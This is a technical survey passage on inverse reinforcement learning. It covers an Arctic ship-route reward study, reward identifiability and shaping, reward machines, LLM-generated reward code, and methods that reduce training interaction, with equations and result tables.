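- The hidden-variable model, PEMIRL, uses a neural network for the reward and adds eight numbers for each ship. A second network infers these numbers from three of the ship's voyages. They are meant to capture things like a captain's caution.
- The control keeps the neural reward, the training method and the training budget of the hidden-variable model, but drops the eight numbers.

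Researchers usually compare only the baseline and the hidden-variable model. These models differ in both the hidden variable and the neural network, so the comparison can't show which one causes an improvement.

### The network explains the gain

The main score is the probability a model assigns to a ship's actual next move, averaged on a logarithmic scale. The control's score is 30.3% higher than the baseline's, while the hidden-variable model's is only about 15% higher. When each ship counts equally, rather than each decision, the control's advantage over the baseline is 50.9%, and adding the hidden variable to the control lowers the score by 16.5%.

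Much of the control's advantage comes from avoiding extreme failures. For the ship that the baseline predicted worst, the typical probability assigned to the actual move rose from 0.6% under the baseline to 22% under the control. The control did better than the baseline on 36 of the 41 test ships.

Vaidheeswaran and colleagues attribute the gain to nonlinear capacity, but the control is also trained differently from the baseline, and its reward can depend on the action as well as the state. The baseline had no products of features, and adding them might have closed part of the gap.

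#### Do ships have hidden preferences?

The ships did behave differently. Knowing which ship made a voyage explains 33% of the variation in measures such as speed and straightness. However, only speed differed strongly between ships, and the models choose only direction, not speed. Much of the difference in speed also came from the routes the ships sailed. On 330 voyages along shared routes, the variance in speed between ships was 3.66 times the variance within ships, but subtracting each route's average speed reduced this ratio to 0.44.

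The eight numbers affected the reward but mostly repeated recorded facts, since a linear formula could use them to recover 63% of the variation in the nine ship features. The researchers then hid those features from every model, so the hidden variable could add information the models lacked, but the control still did better.

PEMIRL's failure on the real voyages may partly reflect a weak method, so it doesn't prove that captains have no hidden preferences. Another test used simulated ships with two different steering habits. A model given each ship's habit could have raised the probability of the actual move by about 14%, but PEMIRL could not separate the two groups.

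### Prediction, routes and transfer disagree

The researchers also planned complete routes with each reward and compared them with the real ones. In a third test, which they call reward transfer, they froze the reward, trained a new policy on it from scratch and counted how often the policy reached its destination.

| Model | Typical probability of the actual move | Planned length ÷ real length | New policy reaches the goal |
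|---|---|---|---|
| Linear baseline | 17% | 0.77 | 17.5% |
| Neural control | 22% | 12–14 | 59.1% |
| Neural, with hidden variable | 20% | 12–14 | 59.2% |
| Random valid moves | 15% | – | 8.9% |

The baseline produced the most realistic routes but was the worst of the three at prediction and transfer. Its routes were typically within 45.6 km of the real ones at their furthest point, although in six examples they followed the right corridor without reaching the goal. The neural rewards produced routes at least 12 times too long. This may be because training tests these rewards only in cells that the ships or the current policy visit, while a planner that considers the whole map can exploit errors elsewhere.

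The best predictor was a network that takes the earlier part of a voyage as input and uses no reward. It gave the actual next move a typical probability of 44%. Learning a reward is therefore worthwhile here only if someone intends to plan with it, so the routes and the transfer test matter more than the prediction score.

The transfer test is easier than its name suggests, because the new policy uses the same map and movement rules. A policy trained on a signal from GAIL, an imitation method that doesn't try to recover a reward, reached the goal 61.7% of the time, about as often as policies trained on the neural rewards. The test shows that a reward can train a new policy, but not that it would still work if the environment changed.

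### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

The control uses adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. This method trains a policy against a discriminator, a classifier that estimates whether a move came from the expert or the policy. Training repeats three steps.

1. Run the current policy π to collect moves.
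2. Train the discriminator on these moves and the expert's. It has the form D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), where f is a neural network.
3. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning, with log D − log(1 − D) as the reward. This equals f − log π(a|s).

At the optimum, the discriminator cannot distinguish the two sources, so D is ½ everywhere and f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. This logarithm is the expert's advantage function, which measures how good each action is compared with the value of the state. Planning with this function reproduces the expert's behaviour in the training environment, but the function mainly records which actions the expert took there.

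Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward term g and a shaping term h:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

When moves are deterministic and the true reward r depends only on the state, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the expert's value function. The two expressions have the same form, so g can match r while h matches V.

Fu and colleagues prove that g then recovers the true reward up to a constant if all states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links joins them. The Arctic map meets this condition because a ship can stay in its cell or move to any neighbour. It is unknown whether captains' rewards depend only on the state.

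The main control in the Arctic study uses f directly, without the split. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues also trained a version with the split, which predicted slightly better and raised the transfer score from 59.1% to 80.9%. Since the map stayed the same, the improvement may have come from g being easier to train on rather than closer to what captains want.

Fu and colleagues did change the environment in their tests. In one, they trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A new policy trained on the state-only reward made the robot turn around and crawl, scoring 130.3, while a policy copied from the original robot scored −58.8. Training on the true reward gave 315.5, so the state-only reward still fell far short. Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance when the environment stays the same. On a standard running task called Half-Cheetah,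 training with the state-only reward gave a score of 892, compared with 1,839 for a reward that could also depend on actions.

Later researchers often found that adversarial IRL transferred poorly. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to unstable training. They derive a condition on the transition probabilities for recovering a state-only reward, and show that large random environments almost always meet it. Real maps are not random, since each cell leads only to its neighbours, so this result is limited evidence for any particular task. They propose using one reinforcement learning algorithm to learn the reward and another to train the new policy.

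### Why a larger class of rewards is more ambiguous

The shaping term h addresses a form of ambiguity called potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Choose any function Φ of the state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every move. The total reward of a path becomes

Σ γᵗ[r(sₜ) + γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = Σ γᵗr(sₜ) + Σ γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Σ γᵗΦ(sₜ)

= Σ γᵗr(sₜ) − Φ(s₀)

Every Φ term after the first cancels, so the total reward of every path from the same starting state changes by the same amount. The best policy therefore stays the same, and no demonstration in this environment can reveal Φ.

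In the lorry example, let Φ be 10 on the clear road and 0 elsewhere. When the reward is written for each state and action, returning to the right lane earns 8.8 instead of −0.2, and staying on the clear road earns −1 instead of 0. Overtaking still has a value of −1 + 0.9 × 8.8 − 0.81 × 10 = −1.18.

If there is an endless line of lorries, returning to the right lane always puts the car behind another one. The best plan under the true reward is then to stay in the left lane, which has a value of −2.8. But the shaped reward still gives 8.8 for every return to the right lane, so a planner using it weaves in and out forever, which has a true value of −6.2.

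The original linear reward cannot have this problem because its two features describe only the state, so it gives the left lane the same reward whatever the driver does next. A neural network that also takes the action as input can represent the shaped reward just as well as the true one, and both fit the demonstrations equally well.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how large this ambiguity is. They assume that the expert maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of its actions, and that the learner knows the expert's policy exactly. For any function v of the state, the reward

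r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

produces that policy, where T gives the transition probabilities. The policy therefore leaves one free number for every state. If all 14,206 Arctic cells allowed all seven actions, a completely flexible reward would have 99,442 values. The policy would determine 85,236 combinations of them and leave 14,206 free, however many voyages the learner saw.

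A linear reward with 20 weights can express few of these alternatives. It excludes the rest by assumption, even though the data have not ruled them out. If the true reward is outside the linear class, the learner may settle on a single, wrong answer.

### What additional information would settle the reward?

Cao and colleagues show that a second expert with the same reward can remove the ambiguity if that expert has a different discount factor or acts in a sufficiently different environment. A single expert's policy reflects both the immediate reward and the value of future states. Changing the weight on the future, or where actions lead, separates the two and determines the reward up to a constant. If the environments are nearly identical, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse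 Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives further conditions for two or three experts, including an exact test for two who differ only in their discount factors.

An anchor action, whose reward is already known in every state, is another solution. If action a₀ always has a reward of zero, Cao and colleagues' formula gives

v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a₀) v(s′) = −λ log π(a₀|s)

Each state has one equation and one unknown, v(s). Because γ is less than 1, the equations have exactly one solution, which also determines every other reward. For a ship, the anchor action might be waiting in place, but only if the designer knows the reward for waiting in every cell. An error in that reward would carry over into all the others.

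The remaining constant does not change which behaviour is best if behaviour continues forever, but it can if an episode ends at a goal. Suppose a ship earns 0.1 for each step at sea and nothing after it arrives. It then earns the most by never arriving. If 0.2 is subtracted from every step, each step loses 0.1 and the shortest voyage is best. The Arctic baseline failed in a similar way in the transfer test, where the new policy's success rate peaked at 38.5% and then fell to 17.5% as the policy learned to loiter in high-reward cells.

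The same issue weakens Vaidheeswaran and colleagues' argument that the nine ship features cannot affect the linear model's choices. They reason that these features add the same constant to every step of a voyage, but that constant changes the value of continuing relative to arriving. When they removed the features, the linear model's prediction score dropped to about the level of random moves.

### Changed environments and wrong assumptions about the expert

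Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the general case, in which the reward can depend on the state, the action and the next state. If the learner's model of the expert is correct and the environment stays the same, every reward that fits leads to optimal behaviour, so the ambiguity does no harm. But if the transition probabilities or the discount factor change at all, the learned reward can be as far from the true one as their measure allows.

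Even a small change in the outcome probabilities or the discount factor can have a large effect. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes, with rewards of +100 and −100. These average to zero, so the demonstrations cannot distinguish them from two rewards of zero. If the probability of the first outcome rises to 51%, the average becomes 2, or 20,000 if the rewards are ±1,000,000. Changing the discount factor from γ₁ to γ₂ has a similar effect, because potential shaping no longer cancels and leaves an extra (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) at every step. Φ can be arbitrarily large, so this term can outweigh the true reward.

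Fu and colleagues' guarantee is consistent with this result because it applies only to rewards that depend on the state alone. That restriction rules out the alternative rewards that cause the problem, but whether it is justified depends on the task.

Skalse and Abate also ask what happens when the learner has the wrong model of the expert. Their answers depend on which model it assumes:

- If the learner assumes that the expert is always optimal, the theory guarantees nothing for any other kind of expert.
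- If it assumes the maximum causal entropy model, it can be wrong about how random the expert is and still rank all policies correctly. It tolerates no other error by this standard.
- If it assumes the Boltzmann model, the older alternative that bases each action's probability on the best reward obtainable after it, it can make the same mistake and still rank all policies correctly. To find only the best policy, it is enough that the expert tries every action sometimes and chooses the best ones most often.

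Errors about the discount factor or the environment are much more serious. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the model of the expert can cause very large errors in the reward. Such errors are likely with people, who don't seem to discount the future at the constant rate that standard models assume. The Arctic study sets the discount factor to 0.99 for every captain and describes the ice by monthly values, while captains probably respond to the ice they see that day.

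These theorems describe the worst case, and typical errors may be smaller. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of the expert caused large errors and a more accurate model reduced them.

### Choosing a reward or an environment

When several rewards fit the demonstrations, the learner still has to choose how to act. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes three existing approaches. A best-case method uses any reward that fits, with no guarantee that it is the right one. A worst-case method minimises the largest possible loss, which can be overly cautious and hard to compute. An average-case method minimises the average loss over all the rewards that fit.

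Lazzati and Metelli choose the average case. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so the policy with the lowest average loss is the best policy for the average reward, called the centroid. In the lorry example, suppose only the left-lane weights −0.2 and −9 remain, and they are equally plausible. Their average is −4.6. With that weight and two lorries to pass, overtaking has a value of about −8.9 and staying behind has a value of −10, so the driver should overtake.

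The result depends on how much weight each reward gets. The most popular choice is to give equal weight to every reward with values between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli show that this makes some expert policies more likely than others before the learner sees any data. They propose weights without this bias and derive a formula for the resulting centroid. Averaging is a sensible way to act under uncertainty, but the centroid may not be close to the expert's reward.

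Adding demonstrators can also shrink the set of rewards that fit, even if no demonstrator is optimal. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) keep only the rewards under which each demonstrator's loss is below a stated limit. They prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges this set, and that enough varied demonstrators can rule out nearly all the wrong rewards. In some of these cases, a maximum entropy method remains wrong by a fixed amount. Their approach requires a reliable limit for each demonstrator, which would be hard to set for 202 ships.

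A learner that can choose where the expert demonstrates can tackle the ambiguity directly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, November 2026) gives a method for choosing among a fixed set of environments that differ only in their transition probabilities and starting states. The method first collects demonstrations in each environment in turn until it has a usable estimate of the reward. From then on, it picks the environment where the expert's behaviour would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

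After n rounds, the largest loss in any of these environments falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, no matter how many environments there are. In Villin and colleagues' experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. It suits simulators and robotics laboratories, where changing the friction or the road conditions is easier than getting more of an expert's time. A shipping company cannot control the ice conditions. The guarantee also applies only to rewards that are linear in known features, so it does not cover neural rewards like those in the Arctic study.

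## Rewards that depend on what has already happened

In all the cases so far, the reward depends only on the learner's current situation and next move. In some tasks, the reward also depends on what happened earlier. Suppose a robot must bring coffee to an office. It should get a reward for reaching the office only if it has already collected the coffee. But the office square has the same features either way, so neither a linear nor a neural reward can distinguish the two cases.

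For example, suppose a robot starts in the middle of a five-square corridor, with a coffee machine at the left end and an office at the right end. An expert starting there walks left to the coffee machine and then right to the office, so the expert leaves the middle square once in each direction. No reward based on position alone can make both moves the single best choice there. With a reward at the office, the robot goes straight there without the coffee. Researchers call the reward in such a task non-Markovian, because it depends on the history as well as the current state.

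### Reward machines

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018 to describe such tasks. A reward machine is a small state machine that takes events as input and outputs rewards. *FORM* (2025) describes the machine's state as an external memory. A labelling function L assigns an event to each state of the environment, such as "coffee" to the square with the coffee machine. The machine uses its current state y and the latest event to look up its next state in a table τ and the reward in a table ϱ.

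The coffee task needs three machine states. In this version, the robot also has to avoid stepping on decorations.

| Machine state | Coffee | Office | Decoration | Other squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Go to "has coffee", 0 | Stay, 0 | Go to "finished", 0 | Stay, 0 |
| Has coffee | Stay, 0 | Go to "finished", 1 | Go to "finished", 0 | Stay, 0 |
| Finished | Stay, 0 | Stay, 0 | Stay, 0 | Stay, 0 |

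Adding the machine's state to the environment's state makes the reward ordinary again. Each joint state is a pair (s, y), and

T′((s, y), a, (s′, y′)) = T(s, a, s′) if y′ = τ(y, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

R′((s, y), a, (s′, y′)) = ϱ(y, L(s′))

where T gives the transition probabilities. The reward now depends only on the current pair and the next one, so standard algorithms such as Q-learning work, as *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) points out. The corridor's five squares become 15 joint states, and the middle square now appears once for each machine state. With γ = 0.9, the middle square is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, without the coffee, because the reward comes on the sixth move. With the coffee it is worth 0.9, and the best direction is reversed.

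### Searching for the most probable machine

A learner that knew the machine could apply ordinary IRL to the joint states. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) infers the machine from the expert's behaviour, without access to any rewards.

Bayesian IRL starts with a prior probability P(R) for each possible reward and updates it using the demonstrations D:

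P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) P(R)

P(D | R) ∝ Πᵢ exp(αQ(sᵢ, λᵢ, aᵢ, R)) / Σₐ exp(αQ(sᵢ, λᵢ, a, R))

This is the Boltzmann model of the expert, with the addition of λᵢ, the sequence of events before action i. Q is the best total reward obtainable after an action, and α sets how reliably the expert chooses good actions. For each candidate machine, the program runs λᵢ through the machine to find the machine's state when the expert acted. In the corridor, going left first is worth 0.59 and going right first is worth 0.48. With α = 50, the value Topper and colleagues use, the expert is about 270 times as likely to go left.

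The candidates are machines with n states, m events and G possible rewards. Each of the nm entries in the first table can take n values, and each of the nm entries in the second can take G values, so there are (nG)^(nm) machines. With three states, three events and two rewards, there are about 10 million. Topper and colleagues exclude machines with unreachable states and those that always give a reward of zero. Their prior favours simple machines, in which most events neither change the state nor earn a reward.

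Ordinary Bayesian IRL can average many sampled rewards, but it isn't clear what the average of two machines would mean. Topper and colleagues instead look for the most probable machine using simulated annealing, a random search that accepts fewer bad moves as it goes on.

1. Start with a random machine R₁.
2. Propose a new machine R₂ by changing each table entry with probability p, with at least one change.
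3. Combine R₂ with the environment, and solve the planning problem to get its Q-values.
4. Replace R₁ with R₂ with probability min(1, (P(D | R₂)/P(D | R₁))^(1/T) × P(R₂)/P(R₁)).
5. Lower the temperature T and the probability p from time to time, and return to step 2.

Standard annealing would also apply the power 1/T to the prior ratio. Suppose the demonstrations are e⁶⁰⁰ times less likely under R₂, while its prior is three times as high because it has one fewer rewarded event. At T = 300, the standard rule accepts R₂ with probability about 0.14, almost the same as with no prior. The modified rule raises this to 0.41. Topper and colleagues also found that changing one entry at a time was not enough to escape poor solutions, so p starts at 0.5.

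They tested the method on three small gridworlds. In the first, the expert must reach a recharging station, avoid lava, and dry off with a towel after touching water. The second is the coffee task, and the third adds a machine with stronger coffee that gives a reward of 2 instead of 1. They ran the search three times for each task and kept the best result.

| | Recharge | Coffee | Two coffees |
|---|---|---|---|
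| Machine states | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Demonstrations × steps in each | 1,000 × 25 | 100 × 100 | 300 × 100 |
| Machines tried per search | 2,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Expert's average reward | 1.0 | 0.55 | 1.37 |
| Learner's average reward | 1.0 | 0.68 | 2.0 |

The learner did better than the expert in two tasks because the expert's actions were deliberately noisy, while the learner optimised the inferred reward fully. But only the coffee machine was exactly right. The recharge machine still gives a reward for recharging while wet, which the expert rarely did. This error did not affect the test because the best route had no water on it, but the learner could fail on a map where the shortest route crosses water. The third machine has one wrong transition, which also did not change the best behaviour.

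Topper and colleagues did not experimentally compare their method with any other. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues had earlier learned history-dependent rewards from behaviour alone, but only all-or-nothing ones, and their method first compares every pair of candidate rules. Topper and colleagues judged that this would take weeks or months with millions of candidate machines. Their own method must be given the number of machine states, the possible reward values and the event labels in advance.

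### Ruling out machines with a logic solver

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) replaces the random search with an exact one. If an expert acts differently in the same square after two different histories, those histories must lead to different machine states. In the corridor, the expert leaves the middle square to the left before the coffee and to the right after it, so the machine needs at least two states. The program collects all such pairs of histories and gives them to a satisfiability solver, which finds true-or-false values that meet a list of logical constraints. The program starts with one machine state and adds more until a solution exists. A standard IRL method then finds the rewards.

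Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length |S|u² are enough to recover a machine that produces the same behaviour as the true one, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is the largest number of machine states allowed. When the true and learned machines run side by side in the environment, there are at most |S|u² combined states, so any longer history repeats one of them. Cutting out the steps between the repeats leaves a shorter history that ends in the same combined state.

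In practice, histories much shorter than the bound can be enough. In one test, a robot patrols four rooms in order on a grid of 16 squares. The bound is 256 events, but histories of six events identified the machine except for the names of its states, and the solver took 0.81 seconds. In a harder block-stacking task, the expert had to avoid one arrangement of the blocks, but it acted at random after both success and failure, so its behaviour did not distinguish the two endings. More than 1,000 machines with four states fitted the behaviour, as did one with three, and exact search cannot remove this kind of ambiguity.

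The theorem assumes that the learner knows the expert's action probabilities after every history up to the required length. The journal version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), extends the results to demonstrations, and its examples include a robotic arm and data from experiments with mice.

Both versions still need someone to label the events. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) remove this requirement in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* by learning the labels and the reward machine together. On the same patrol task, histories of up to nine steps produced 414 million conflicting pairs, which took up nearly 25 GB. The researchers reduced this to 292,000 pairs by asking about the expert's behaviour only where the remaining candidates were most evenly split. The process still took about an hour for a 16-square grid, which shows that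 providing labels saves a lot of computation.

### Temporal logic as side information

A designer who knows part of the task in advance can express it as a rule in temporal logic, which describes sequences of events with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) and *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) give the learner such a rule alongside the demonstrations. The learned policy must satisfy the rule with at least a chosen probability. To check this, the program turns the rule into a state machine and combines it with the environment, much as with a reward machine. The rule restricts the policy, but the learned reward still depends only on the current state and action.

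The learner in this work also sees only part of the environment, such as the ground near a robot. The program therefore estimates the probability b_t(s) that the expert was in state s at step t. The 2023 method allows any differentiable reward R_θ, and its training gradient is again the learner's expected reward gradient minus the expert's:

∇f(θ) = Σ ν(s, a) ∇R_θ(s, a) − (1/N) Σ_τ Σ_t γᵗ Σ_s b_t(s) ∇R_θ(s, a_t)

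Here ν(s, a) is the discounted number of times the learner takes action a in state s, and τ runs over the N demonstrations. In the 2021 version the reward is linear, so the program can compute the expert's feature totals from the demonstrations just once. With a nonlinear reward, ∇R_θ changes with θ, so the program has to go through the demonstrations again at every update. The rewards in the reported experiments are still weighted sums of features, and Djeumou and colleagues leave neural networks to future work.

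In a small maze, the learner could see only the walls around it. When the expert could see everything, a learner with neither memory nor a rule against entering traps lost 57% of its performance. Ten memory states reduced the loss to 18%, and the rule almost removed it. In a harder game, where the learner had to reach an exit without two patrolling players detecting it, learning succeeded only with a rule.

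The researchers also used ten human demonstrations of driving a simulated ground robot, in which the driver often crossed gravel although the true reward penalised it heavily. The learner avoided gravel only when it was given the rule "no gravel until the goal". These rules already specify much of the desired behaviour, so some of the improvement comes from the designer rather than the demonstrations.

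Planning with partial observations is also slow. Finding one policy, which is a single pass of the inner loop, took nearly an hour on a game with about 20,000 states.

### Rewards written as program code

A language model can also write a reward as a program. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) generates Python reward functions from demonstrations, without using a description of the task.

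1. The language model sees sample states from the expert and from a random policy, and writes several reward functions.
2. The program scores each function by how well it separates expert states from the others, using the discriminator from adversarial IRL.
3. The language model receives the code of a high-scoring function with examples that it scores badly, and writes a new version. The program keeps the best functions and repeats this step.
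4. If necessary, reinforcement learning trains a policy on the best function, and the states it visits become new negative examples.

The researchers tested GRACE on BabyAI, a set of simple gridworld tasks. The table gives the success rates of policies trained on each reward. "New" marks tasks the researchers created so that the language model could not have seen them in public code.

| Task | True reward | GRACE, 8 demonstrations | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations |
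|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Pick up an object at a given location | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Place an object between others (new) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Open the matching door (new) | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

GRACE did at least as well as GAIL with 250 times fewer demonstrations. However, GRACE had an advantage because its code reads a grid of numbers that already identify each object and colour, while GAIL's reward model had to work from images. GRACE also fell well short of the true reward on one of the new tasks, so the language model's prior knowledge may account for some of GRACE's success on familiar tasks.

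On four simulated walking and running tasks, GRACE needed about 2,000 calls to the language model per task. It outperformed GAIL trained on 200 demonstrations on three tasks but did worse on Humanoid, the most complex. Sapora and colleagues suspect the language model interpreted long lists of numbers poorly. They consider neural networks better suited to inputs such as images.

A program could easily use a variable to track whether the robot has the coffee. But GRACE's reward functions take only the current state as input, so they cannot express the coffee task unless the state includes that information.

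### When is the structure worth having?

People can check a structured reward by reading it. Topper and colleagues found the errors in their recharge and two-coffee machines this way, although the errors did not show in the learner's scores. A reward machine is also easy to move to a new building, because it refers to coffee and offices instead of particular squares. The designer only has to label the new map and run the planner again. Similarly, when GRACE learned many BabyAI tasks together, it wrote few new helper functions after the tenth round and mostly reused existing ones, such as one that finds the learner's position.

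Structure does not always reduce the number of demonstrations needed. GRACE needed eight per task, but learning the coffee reward machine took 10,000 recorded steps. The search also takes a lot of computation because a reward machine's tables have no gradient to follow. Topper and colleagues had to solve a separate planning problem for every machine they tried, or 30,000 for the two coffees. According to *FORM*, learning quickly becomes infeasible as the number of machine states or event types grows. These methods are therefore poorly suited to updating a reward while the expert is still acting.

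Most of them also depend on event labels, and a designer who can supply the right labels may not need a reward machine. If the robot's state records whether it is carrying coffee, the reward is 1 when the robot is carrying coffee at the office, and a linear reward can include that conjunction as a single feature. A reward machine is more useful when the designer can name the events that might matter but doesn't know which ones do, or in what order.

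## Simulated locomotion and a real robot: making training cheaper

In the coffee gridworlds, the program had the exact outcome of every move. A walking robot's states are continuous, however, and nobody can write down precisely how its legs respond to the motors, so the inner loop uses reinforcement learning by trial and error.

Training of this kind requires computation, interaction and demonstrations. Computation takes processor time and memory. Interaction is the number of steps the learner takes in its environment, which on a physical robot also means wear and hours of supervision. Demonstrations take up the expert's time. A method that reduces one of these requirements may leave the other two unchanged, so "faster" can mean different things. Most methods for reducing them work with both linear and neural rewards.

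### Why exploring from the start takes so long

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that IRL's two nested loops repeatedly solve a reinforcement learning problem, even though imitating an expert should be easier than reinforcement learning.

Swamy and colleagues use a branching tree to show how much interaction standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can need. At each of T steps, the learner picks one of A branches, and only one of the A^T leaves has a reward. The expert always takes the leftmost branch. With two branches and 20 steps, the tree has about a million leaves. The learner gets no feedback until it reaches the rewarded leaf, so in the worst case it has to try them all. Each update can also move the learned reward to a different leaf, which restarts the search. The researchers prove that standard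 IRL can need on the order of A^T interactions just to come within half of the best possible value.

The expert's path makes most of this search unnecessary. Suppose a simulator can place the learner at the last fork on that path. The learner tries both branches and finds that the left one earns the reward. It then starts one fork earlier and tries both branches there, using the choice it has already learned when it reaches the last fork. Working back to the root this way takes 40 short trials instead of a million.

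A learner that starts only on the expert's path may never find a reward on a distant leaf. This does no harm, because the learner only has to do as well as the expert under each reward function, and the expert gets nothing from a leaf it never visits.

For general problems, Swamy and colleagues prove that each round of training needs at most

O( T³A²/ε² · log(|Π||F|/δ) )

interactions. Here |Π| and |F| are the numbers of candidate policies and rewards, ε is the allowed error, and δ is the probability of failure. In the tree there are A^T of each, but the logarithm turns this into a term that grows only in proportion to T. With two branches, 100 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 57 billion interactions before its constant factor. That is far too many to be practical, but the tree has about 10³⁰ leaves.

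### How restarts can hide an early mistake

When training episodes start at random points on the expert's path, a learner can have a low average error in training but a high loss in the real task. Suppose a task lasts 100 steps, and a wrong first step sends the learner over a cliff, for a loss of 1 at every step from then on. The learner makes this mistake 10% of the time and is otherwise perfect. Only one in 100 training episodes starts at the first step, so the average error per step is 0.1 × 1/100 = 0.001. In the real task every episode starts there, so the average loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10.

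A training error of ε after restarts allows a loss of up to εT², the same quadratic worst case as behavioural cloning. Here that is 0.001 × 100² = 10. If every training episode had begun at the true start, the measured error would have been 0.1, and the loss would grow only as that error times T.

They can still do better than cloning in practice, because the learner plays each episode to the end and sees the consequences of its choices. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a three-row corridor in which the expert walks along the middle row and only the bottom row is bad. If the learner's second step sometimes slips downwards, cloning still copies the expert's straight first step. A learner that plays out the whole episode finds that moving up first makes the slip harmless.

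#### The FILTER mixture

FILTER, the practical version of the method, mixes the two kinds of start. An episode begins on an expert's path with probability α and at the normal start otherwise. If the average error is ε₁ from the expert's states and ε₂ from normal starts, at least one of the learned policies loses no more than

min(ε₁T², ε₂T)

compared with the expert. Swamy and colleagues could not prove that training on the mixture makes either error small, so the case for mixing rests on experiments.

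They tested FILTER on simulated walking robots and on two versions of a maze for a four-legged robot, with 25 demonstrations per task. Cloning already matches the expert with that many demonstrations, so in the walking tasks they sometimes replaced the learner's action with a random one. FILTER found good policies with significantly fewer interactions than an improved version of GAIL in four of the five environments. For walking, it worked best to start half the episodes on the expert's path. In the maze, where exploration is harder, it worked best to start all of them there.

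FILTER saves interaction but not demonstrations. It also needs a simulator that can put the learner in any chosen state.

### Reusing the expert's data

*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot learning a backflip. Nobody can restart the robot in mid-air, but a learner that can't restart on the expert's path can still learn from the expert's recorded moves.

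Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep a memory of past moves and train on random batches from it. In *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, Wu and Choudhury (2024) made two changes to such an algorithm. One was to fill half of each batch with the expert's moves, so the learner did not have to discover high-reward states by itself. Learning was worse when batches contained only expert moves, because nothing lowered the estimated value of other states.

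The second change affects how the learner estimates the value of the next state. Normally it uses the action its own policy would take there, which may be a poor one early in training. For the expert's moves, the program also has the action the expert took next, a_E, and it combines this with the learner's own action a:

V(s′) = α log( exp(Q(s′, a_E)/α) + exp(Q(s′, a)/α) )

α sets how strongly the formula favours the better of the two actions. When α = 1, an expert action worth 10 and a learner action worth 4 give an estimate of about 10.002, whereas the learner's action alone would give 4. The value estimates can therefore improve before the policy does.

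The table gives the number of iterations needed to reach 70% of the expert's performance on four simulated walking and running tasks.

| Task | Maximum entropy IRL | With expert moves in memory | With both changes | Speed-up from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 126 | 83 | 7 | 18 times |
| HalfCheetah | 245 | 234 | 115 | 2.13 times |
| Walker2d | 296 | 160 | 88 | 3.36 times |
| Ant | 242 | 129 | 93 | 2.6 times |

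Putting the expert's moves in memory gives a speed-up of only 1.05 to 1.9 times, so on Hopper and HalfCheetah most of the gain comes from the second change. Each iteration uses 5,000 steps of interaction to train the policy and 10,000 more to update the reward, so on Hopper the two changes together save about 1.8 million steps. The figures are based on iteration counts and do not measure how much processor time the method saves.

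#### Pessimism about unfamiliar actions

Even with expert data in memory, an ordinary algorithm may still explore worse options. In the branching tree, the data show that the leftmost path is good, but the algorithm may try the other paths to find out that they are worse. Wu and colleagues avoid this by making the learner assume that actions outside its data have low value. They borrow the technique from offline reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed set of recordings and has to avoid overestimating the value of actions missing from them. Their learner still interacts with the environment and adds its own moves to the data, so it can learn to recover from mistakes.

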